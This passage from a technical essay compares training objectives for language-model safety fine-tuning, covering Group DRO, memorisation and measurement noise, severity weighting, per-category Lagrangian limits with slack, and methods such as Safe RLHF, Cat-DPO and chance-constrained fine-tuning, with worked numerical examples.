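| How the researchers limited memorisation | Average-loss training (%) | Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, trained to convergence | 41.1 | 41.1 |
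| Strong penalty on large parameters | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |

With the usual settings, both methods classified at least 99.9% of the training photographs correctly in every group. Their training losses were close to zero, so Group DRO had almost no differences between groups to act on, and multiplying a loss near zero by a larger weight barely changes the model. The models did poorly only on new photographs. Group DRO still helped somewhat on Waterbirds, scoring 76.9% compared with 60.0% for the other method.

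Early stopping ends training before the model can fit every example, and a strong penalty on large parameters has a similar effect. Average-loss training then fits the rare group poorly, while Group DRO continues to reduce that group's loss.

The C/√n adjustment compensates for the remaining memorisation by adding more to the loss of small groups. The square root comes from theoretical bounds on the gap between training and test performance, which shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the group's size. On Waterbirds, the adjustment cut the worst group's errors by more than a third but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

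Like the entropies in excess loss, the adjustment is a constant for each group, so it matters only in Group DRO, where it enters the exponent at every update. Suppose a safety dataset has 400 examples of fraud and 25 of self-harm, and C is 2. The adjustments are 0.1 for fraud and 0.4 for self-harm. After several passes through the data, the loss on both is 0.02, so the adjusted losses differ only because of the adjustments. A hundred more updates with a step size of 0.1 would move 95% of the weight to self-harm. But the model has already memorised those 25 examples, so giving them more weight would teach it very little. The adjustment is therefore most useful with early stopping or a strong penalty, as in the Waterbirds experiment.

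In pretraining, the model sees most text only once, so the loss on each new batch is a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text. Safety fine-tuning often goes through a few hundred or a few thousand examples several times, and from the second pass onward the loss partly reflects how well the model has memorized them. A developer can hold back some examples from each category and use only their losses to set the weights. The drawback is greatest for the categories that most need help, because they tend to be small. Holding back five of the 25 self-harm examples removes a fifth of that category's training data and gives an estimate based on five replies.

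### How chance picks the worst category

Small samples are a problem for the harmful-response rate too. With n independent test prompts and a true rate p, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 50 prompts and a true rate of 10%, the standard error of a category's measured rate is about 4.2 percentage points, so a single category will usually measure between 6% and 14%. But Group DRO gives extra weight to the category with the highest measured rate, and the highest of many noisy measurements is nearly always too high. If 20 categories all have a true rate of 10%, the worst will appear to be near 18% and the best near 3%, and chance alone will determine which one gets extra weight.

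With 500 prompts per category, the apparent worst would be around 12.5%, but each measurement would then take 10,000 replies and as many judgments.

The errors also build up, since exponential weights depend on the sum of all the losses so far. With fresh prompts at every update, the noise in the logarithm of a weight behaves like a random walk and grows with the square root of the number of updates. After 100 updates with a step size of 10, its standard deviation would be about 4.2. If chance left the logarithm of one category's weight one standard deviation below another's, that category would have about 70 times less weight. Training would normally lower the rate in the category with more weight and slow this drift. If the developer reused the same 50 prompts every time, the errors would keep the same sign and the gap would grow much faster.

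### What the remedies cost

A moving average reduces noise. If the true rate is steady, giving the newest value a 12% weight, as Panaganti and colleagues do, cuts a standard error of 4.2 points to about 1.1. But the average takes five or six updates to reflect half of a sudden change in the true rate. This delay could matter in the training runs that Zang and colleagues measured, where the worst source changed every few dozen steps.

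A smaller step size also averages over more measurements, but it slows the response to real differences. With a quarter of the step size, the same shift takes four times as many updates and has half the noise. A short fine-tuning run may end before the category that needs more weight receives it.

Methods that draw from only one category at a time have an extra source of noise, the bandit correction that divides a category's loss by the probability q of drawing it. The estimate counts as zero whenever the category does not come up. It is right on average, because q × (L/q) = L, but its standard deviation is

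L × √((1 − q)/q)

If a category has a loss of 0.5 and a 0.02 probability of being drawn, its estimated loss is 25 about once in 50 draws and zero the rest of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Even with a step size of 0.1, one estimate of 25 multiplies the category's weight by 12 before normalisation. A minimum probability of 0.05 would limit the multiplier to at most 2.7. But with 20 categories, that minimum would fix every category's probability at 0.05 and leave no room for adaptive weights.

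Panaganti and colleagues include a similar correction as an option, dividing a group's score by its share of the batch. They set a minimum for that share so that a group with very few examples in the batch cannot get an enormous score, and they also clip the scores. Including every category in each batch is simpler and makes the correction unnecessary, but it may leave only a few examples of each.

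Trimming removes a category's highest-loss examples before averaging the rest. This protects against wrong labels, but it can also remove real failures. In the hypothetical weapons category, trimming the worst 5% could remove exactly the repair prompts. Limiting sudden jumps in a category's mean is safer, because a persistent problem will still show up.

### Bayesian domain reweighting

Two methods from 2026 are designed to keep domain weights steady. ByDoRe, introduced in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, replaces DoReMi's single set of weights with a probability distribution over possible mixtures. At each step, a small neural network takes the current loss on every domain and sets the parameters of this distribution. ByDoRe draws a mixture from the distribution and trains the proxy model on data in those proportions. It adjusts the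 network to favour mixtures that lower the loss on separate validation data, with a penalty for moving far from a uniform distribution. The final weights are the mean of the distribution.

In the main experiment, a proxy with 1 million parameters chose the weights for a 1-billion-parameter model, using 17 domains from The Pile. The larger model trained on 150 billion tokens and averaged 48.50% on 13 tests, compared with 47.94% for DoReMi's weights. Finding the weights took about 1/87 as much computation as DoReMi. In a second experiment, which focused on GitHub and company emails, the corresponding scores were 38.35% and 38.18%. Accuracy improved only slightly in both experiments, so the main advantage is the computation saved.

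ByDoRe optimizes performance on its validation data rather than on the worst domain. In these experiments, the validation data came from Pile-CC, a collection of web pages. When the researchers learned a single set of weights instead of a probability distribution over weights, the weights swung sharply and ended up almost entirely on Pile-CC. For safety training, the validation set would need examples from every harm category, and even then its average loss could hide poor performance on one of them.

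### Robust scheduling in distillation

In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (November 2026), Chen, Lin and colleagues kept a worst-case objective but redesigned the signals it uses. They trained a 3-billion-parameter student model to imitate three specialist models, one each for mathematics, code and instruction following. The student writes a response, the specialist for that domain gives its own probabilities for each token, and the loss is the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the specialist's.

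Plain Group DRO was unstable in this setting. The worst domain changed 52 times in 145 steps. In 54% of the steps without sudden spikes, the losses of the two worst domains differed by less than one standard deviation of the noise. At one point, the code loss rose to about 30 times its usual level within a dozen steps. The weight on code rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until the end of training, even though code was no longer the worst domain.

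The new method, RDS-MOPD, computes the mixture in three steps:

1. Compare each new loss with the median of that domain's recent losses, and limit how many times larger or smaller it can be.
2. Give larger shares to domains that still have much to learn and are improving quickly. If the differences are within the noise, keep the shares close to equal.
3. Compare each domain's smoothed loss with its own lowest level so far, and increase the share of any domain that has got worse.

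The program recomputes the mixture each time instead of multiplying the previous weights, so a spike has no permanent effect. The researchers added a one-step spike of 64 times the normal loss to a recorded run. Forty steps later, the shares were still off by 0.027 without the limit, but by only 0.002 with it. The rule that keeps the shares near equal in noisy periods also worked. When the gaps were smaller than the noise, the shares ranged from 0.15 to 0.65 without the rule and from 0.17 to 0.40 with it.

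RDS-MOPD had the best score on five of six tests and an average rank of 1.50 among seven methods, compared with 3.42 for plain Group DRO. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 26.72%, compared with 23.85% for plain Group DRO. It did not have the best score on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar kinds of instructions, where it scored 23.08% and plain Group DRO scored 23.42%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the new rules, because RDS-MOPD resampled the data while plain Group DRO reweighted the losses. In tests with one run per version, removing the noise rule lowered all six scores, removing the protection for domains that had got worse lowered five, and removing the limit on spikes lowered four.

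The researchers also tested what happens when a specialist becomes unreliable, which is similar to a safety judge failing partway through training. They added noise to the code specialist's probabilities from step 30, which made the code loss about 2.5 times larger. Over the next 30 steps, RDS-MOPD's share for code differed from its share in a noise-free run by an average of only 0.011. An earlier method that follows each domain's progress cut code's share to 0.179 of the data and moved most of the difference to mathematics.

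For harm categories, the main difficulty is that RDS-MOPD judges whether a category is getting worse by comparing its loss with its own best level. Suppose the loss on fraud falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.3, while the loss on self-harm has stayed at 0.9 since training began. RDS-MOPD would increase fraud's share because its loss is 50% above its best level. Self-harm would get no such increase because it is still at its best level, and its basic share would also be small because it is not improving. The rule could help stop a model from losing protection it already has, but it would give too small a share to a category that the model never learned to handle safely.

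## Worst category, fixed limits or severity: which objective to choose

Even with perfect measurements, a developer would still have to decide whether the worst category should get the most training. The case for giving it priority has four premises:

1. The developer does not know what mix of requests the model will receive.
2. A given loss means the same thing in every category.
3. More training can lower the highest loss.
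4. Lowering it costs little in the other categories.

### Testing the four premises

Developers know more about the mix of requests than the argument assumes, because they can count past requests by category. In the invented example with harmful-response rates of 2% for category A and 30% for B, suppose B has never made up more than a fifth of requests. The highest average rate for any such mix is 7.6%. Cutting A's rate by one point lowers that average by 0.8 points, while the same cut to B's lowers it by only 0.2, so A may be the better target even though B is far less protected. However, past requests came from people using an earlier model. People who want harmful help repeat what works and tell others, so a weak category can attract more requests. This objection is convincing for fraud but less so for self-harm, where people in distress probably don't choose their questions by how well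 the model is protected.

The weakest premise is that losses are comparable. Excess loss corrects for how predictable the text is, and human labels can correct for a judge's errors, but neither accounts for some harms being much worse than others.

The third premise fails if the worst category's rate is already at its minimum, or if a judge's false alarms keep the measured rate high, as the GPT-5 grader's did for violence. But a rate that seems to be at its minimum may fall further once the developer adds better data.

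Lowering the worst loss can also raise other losses sharply. In the earlier one-parameter example, a small gain on self-harm quadrupled the loss on fraud. The best evidence that this trade-off can be small comes from *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026), which fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a safety limit on every example. Compared with a limit on the average, this cut the mean safety loss on the worst 5% of test examples from 0.31 to 0.09. The model also stayed closer to the helpful model it was imitating, with a KL divergence of 0.19 instead of 0.38. A limit on the average gives the safety loss the same weight on easy and hard examples, which is more than some of the easy ones need.

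### Equal loss is not equal harm

Suppose a model fails on 5% of requests for insults and 1% of requests about mass-casualty weapons. Group DRO on these rates would put 98% of the weight on insults after ten updates with a step size of 10, a priority few people would endorse.

The obvious correction is to multiply each category's loss, L, by a severity score, s, and minimise the highest value of s × L. Weapons then rank first only if their severity score is more than five times that of insults. With scores of 3 for weapons and 1 for insults, the adjusted failure rates are 3% and 5%, and insults still get 88% of the weight. With a score of 100, weapons stay first until their failure rate drops below 0.05%. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 test prompts with no failures.

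Published severity scales offer a starting point for choosing these numbers. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, labelled 265,000 question-and-answer pairs by harm category and severity. They drew on sources including film and game ratings, the US emergency agency FEMA and Anthropic's policy on dangerous AI capabilities.

| Level | Impact | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight personal discomfort or limited effect on society, within the law | Simple personal measures |
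| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, possibly including death | Government or professional help |
| Severe | Large-scale casualties, economic losses or environmental damage | National or international resources |

Under this scale, one person's death is moderate. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, scores harm from 0 to 10 and puts lethal harm in its top band, 7 to 10. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses World Health Organization labels, where death is the highest level. A developer who based multipliers on the first scale would give suicide medium priority, but using either of the others would give it top priority.

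The levels also only rank severe harm above minor harm, without fixing whether it counts three times as much or a thousand times. *HALF* (2025), a test of bias in language models, assigns weights of 3, 2 and 1 to severe, moderate and mild areas of use. With that ratio, insults would still outrank weapons in the example. The researchers who built each test chose its scale, and the developer of a commercial model would presumably do the same. Since extra refusals also hurt the developer, it should publish the multipliers so that outside experts and the people at risk can challenge them.

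One multiplier per category is crude because severity varies within a category. Under privacy violations, Ji, Hong and colleagues include both revealing a friend's contact details and leaking millions of sensitive records. Splitting their 19 categories into three severity levels would give 55 groups, because copyright has no severe level and human trafficking has no minor one. Labelling severity automatically would introduce errors. Their classifier found only 64% of the severe pairs, so over a third of those pairs would not receive the large multipliers meant for them.

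The likelihood that a harmful reply leads to real damage also matters. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) scores likelihood and severity separately, and the likelihood depends on the user. For example, advice to take on a large debt is more dangerous for someone with no income.

Severity weights can reduce the damage that safety measures do to ordinary replies, but they can also let more attacks succeed. *TRACE* (2026) presents a method that edits harmful concepts inside a model, with stronger edits for more harmful concepts. In a test on Qwen3-8B, giving every harmful concept a weight of one instead lowered the success rate of attacks from 41% to 17%, but raised the number of safe replies that failed a basic quality check from 10 to 30 out of 200. The equal weights presumably made the edits stronger overall, so the test does not isolate the effect of severity.

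### A limit for each category

Instead of ranking categories, a developer can set a highest acceptable loss for each, c_g, and train the model to be as helpful as possible within those limits:

minimise L₀ subject to L_g ≤ c_g for every category g

Here L₀ is the loss on ordinary tasks. The standard approach gives each limit a multiplier λ_g, which cannot be negative, and combines everything in one expression called the Lagrangian:

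L₀ + Σ λ_g (L_g − c_g)

The model's parameters change to lower this expression, while the multipliers change to raise it. The slope with respect to λ_g is L_g − c_g, the amount by which the category exceeds its limit. A step uphill with step size η therefore gives

new λ_g = max(0, λ_g + η (L_g − c_g))

The multiplier grows while the category is over its limit and shrinks once it is under. The table shows two updates with η = 100, starting from multipliers of zero. The third group contains harmless prompts, and its rate is the share of them that the model refuses.

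| Group | Limit | Rate, step 1 | Multiplier | Rate, step 2 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 | 0.05% | 0.85 |
| Insults | 6% | 5% | 0 | 4% | 0 |
| Harmless prompts | 3% | 2% | 0 | 5% | 2.0 |

Insults have the highest rate at the first step but get no extra weight, because 5% is within their limit. After the second step, weapons are also within their limit, but their multiplier barely falls. A rate cannot drop below zero, so with a limit of 0.1% the multiplier can shrink by at most 0.1 per update. A category with a strict limit therefore keeps its extra weight long after it has met the limit.

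Group DRO's weights behave differently because they have to sum to one. The reason becomes clear if the worst-group problem is written as a search for the lowest common limit, t, that every category can meet. Its Lagrangian is

t + Σ λ_g (L_g − t) = t (1 − Σ λ_g) + Σ λ_g L_g

Since t can take any value, the expression has a lowest value only if the multipliers sum to one. The first term then disappears, leaving the Group DRO objective. With fixed limits, the multipliers don't have to sum to one. If every category meets its limit, all the multipliers can fall to zero, and training can concentrate on helpfulness. If every category gets worse by the same amount, all the multipliers rise faster, while Group DRO's weights change as they would have without the decline.

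Limits can also represent severity. With s = 1 for insults and s = 100 for weapons, requiring s × L to stay below 5% is the same as limiting L to 5% for insults and 0.05% for weapons. Limits seem the better default for safety training, because people can debate an acceptable failure rate more easily than an abstract multiplier, and testers can check whether the model meets the limit. Worst-category training is more useful when nobody can defend a particular limit and the aim is to get every category's failure rate as low as possible.

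### From one limit to many

The first well-known use of this approach in language model training had just one limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm. They would have liked to keep the cost of every response below zero, but this was hard to achieve with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Their multiplier follows an exponential version of the rule,

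new ln λ = ln λ + α λ × (average cost − limit)

where α is the step size. They also divide the model's update by 1 + λ. Helpfulness then has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and safety a weight of λ/(1 + λ), so these two weights sum to one, but safety's share can shrink towards zero when the model is safe enough.

After three rounds of training Alpaca-7B, an early open model, the share of its responses that human labellers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. New data collected between rounds contributed to the drop. In a separate comparison, the researchers replaced the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. With the extreme weights, the model lost either helpfulness or safety, and even the moderate weights did worse than the adaptive multiplier.

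The labels covered 14 harm categories, but training combined them into one cost. A model could therefore meet the limit by being very safe in easy categories and unsafe in a hard one. A model can also meet an average limit while many of its individual responses exceed it. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) applies the same kind of multiplier to DPO. One version had an average cost of −0.58, just within its limit of zero, but the reported spread across responses was 16.70. If that is a standard deviation and the costs follow a bell curve, about 49% of responses were on the harmful side of zero.

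Separate limits help only if each one covers a narrow enough group of harms. *MultiRisk* (2025) sets limits on several risk scores at once, but one score averages the probabilities of violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm, so it can stay within its limit even when the rate of one of these harms is high.

*Cat-DPO*, the April 2026 method from Yang and colleagues, gives each harm category its own constraint and puts the pressure in a safety margin. A common form of preference loss with a margin γ, described in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), is

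−log σ(r_w − r_l − γ)

where r_w and r_l are the model's scores for the better and worse responses. If the better response leads by 2, the loss is 0.13 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 2, and the pull on the model is about four times as strong. A larger margin therefore keeps training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

An earlier method, SafeDPO, uses the same margin for every kind of harm. *BSO* (2026) explains that SafeDPO swaps the order of any pair in which people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, then applies the margin to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues) reports nearly perfect safety but acknowledges that the model becomes more conservative. Cat-DPO tightens a category's margin while the model still gives unsafe responses there and relaxes it as the model improves, which should reduce unnecessary refusals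 in categories that are already safe.

Yang and colleagues tested Cat-DPO on two language models against six other preference-training methods. They report better overall helpfulness and harmlessness, less variation in safety between categories and a smaller gap between the best and worst categories. The smaller gap is encouraging, but safety in the worst category matters more, because a gap can also shrink when the best category gets worse.

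### Limiting how many examples get worse

Some later work limits the spread of harm as well as its average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF, one with a high-confidence guarantee and one that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use a chance constraint, which limits how often something bad may happen. For each safety example, they measure Δ, the rise in the log loss on the safe reply since fine-tuning began. Their rule is

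share of examples with Δ > τ ≤ α

In the main experiments, τ is 0.1 and α is 0.05, so at most 5% of the safe replies may lose more than about a tenth of their original probability. A limit on the average does not give this protection. If Δ is 1.0 on 5% of examples and zero on the rest, the mean is only 0.05, but each affected reply has lost 63% of its probability.

A count of examples changes in jumps and has no useful slope, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp, max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0), which simplifies to 10 × max(Δ, 0) with their setting of β = 10. The training constraint is therefore a strict limit of 0.005 on the mean clipped excess loss, which is the rise in loss over the starting model, with any fall counted as zero. This guarantees the 5% rule on the examples it covers, but it gives an example that has become much worse no more weight than one that has become slightly worse.

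At each step, the algorithm checks whether the ordinary fine-tuning update would break the constraint. If so, it changes the update just enough to prevent this. The strength of the correction depends only on the current step, so it does not build up over steps as a multiplier does. Noise in small batches can still cause violations, and the extra calculation roughly doubles the time per step.

The researchers tested the method by fine-tuning models on school mathematics after making half of the training examples harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, followed by accuracy in mathematics.

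| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 35.0 / 17.0 | 63.7 / 63.3 | 36.0 / 26.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 54.6 / 25.0 | 68.1 / 30.0 | 54.8 / 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6 / 17.5 | 89.4 / 35.5 | 79.4 / 26.8 |

The constraint kept harm close to its starting level, though the smaller Qwen model lost most of the gain in mathematics. Measuring harm against the starting model has a drawback, because the Llama model met the method's aim while responding harmfully to 79% of the test prompts.

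The 5% allowance covers all harm categories together. With 5,000 safety examples, 250 may get worse by more than the threshold, which could include every example in a category of 200. Applying the rule to each category separately would prevent this. A developer would also need an absolute limit for any category that was unsafe to begin with.

### When a category cannot meet its limit

*Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) points out that if the limits are too strict, there may be no parameters that meet them all. Suppose the limit for violence is 5%, but the grader's false alarms keep the measured rate at 9.7%. With η = 100, the multiplier for violence grows by 4.7 at every update. The violence term eventually dominates training, and the model becomes less helpful without becoming safer.

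A common remedy is to let each category exceed its limit by an amount u_g, called slack, and to charge for it:

minimise L₀ + β Σ u_g² subject to L_g ≤ c_g + u_g

The marginal penalty on slack, 2βu_g, equals the multiplier at the best choice of u_g. With β = 100 and an unavoidable excess of 0.047, the multiplier stops at 9.4 instead of growing forever. A simpler version uses a fixed penalty per unit of slack. As *Constrained Convolutional Neural Networks for Weakly Supervised Segmentation* (2015) explains, that fixed penalty is then an upper limit on the multiplier. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) adds that this form of penalty tends to relax only a few constraints.

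Severity also matters when setting the penalty for slack. A developer could set it at 1,000 per unit for weapons and 10 for insults, so that training relaxes the limit on insults first. A low penalty can undo much of the protection. In one test by Hounie and colleagues, a classifier judged 96% of responses harmless with no slack, 77% with a penalty of β = 20 and 60% with β = 10. A category that still needs slack at the end of training has missed its target, and the developer has to decide whether to collect better data, filter those requests or hold back the model.

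### Keeping the model from refusing everything

A model that refuses every request meets every limit on harm, so fixed limits need a group of harmless prompts, just as group-robust preference optimisation does. Training should keep the refusal rate low in that group. In Group DRO, a model that always refuses would then have a worst-group rate of 100%. With fixed limits, refusals get their own limit and multiplier, like the 3% limit in the earlier table.

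Hounie and colleagues apply this idea to every prompt. The probability of a refusal must stay above one threshold on each harmful prompt and below another on each harmless one. Their model refused all the harmful test prompts, and its win rate on a helpfulness test dropped by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with average limits or the other methods they tested lowered it by 9%.

For some requests, no model can meet both limits. For example, an account's owner and a thief can ask how to regain access in identical words. A model that either refuses or gives full instructions must then refuse both people with the same probability. To keep harmful responses to the thief below 5%, it must refuse more than 95% of the time, but a 3% limit on refusing the owner means it can refuse at most 3% of the time.

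A third kind of reply, such as directing the user to the provider's identity check, can resolve the conflict because it helps the owner without helping the thief. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* scores each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, then multiplies the two scores to get the reward. Full instructions for breaking into an account might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while directing the user to the identity check might score 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7. Minor violations lose only part of the safety score, but any definite violation can score 0, so an obvious insult and a weapons recipe may get the same reward. The developer would still need separate limits or severity weights to treat the weapons recipe as worse.
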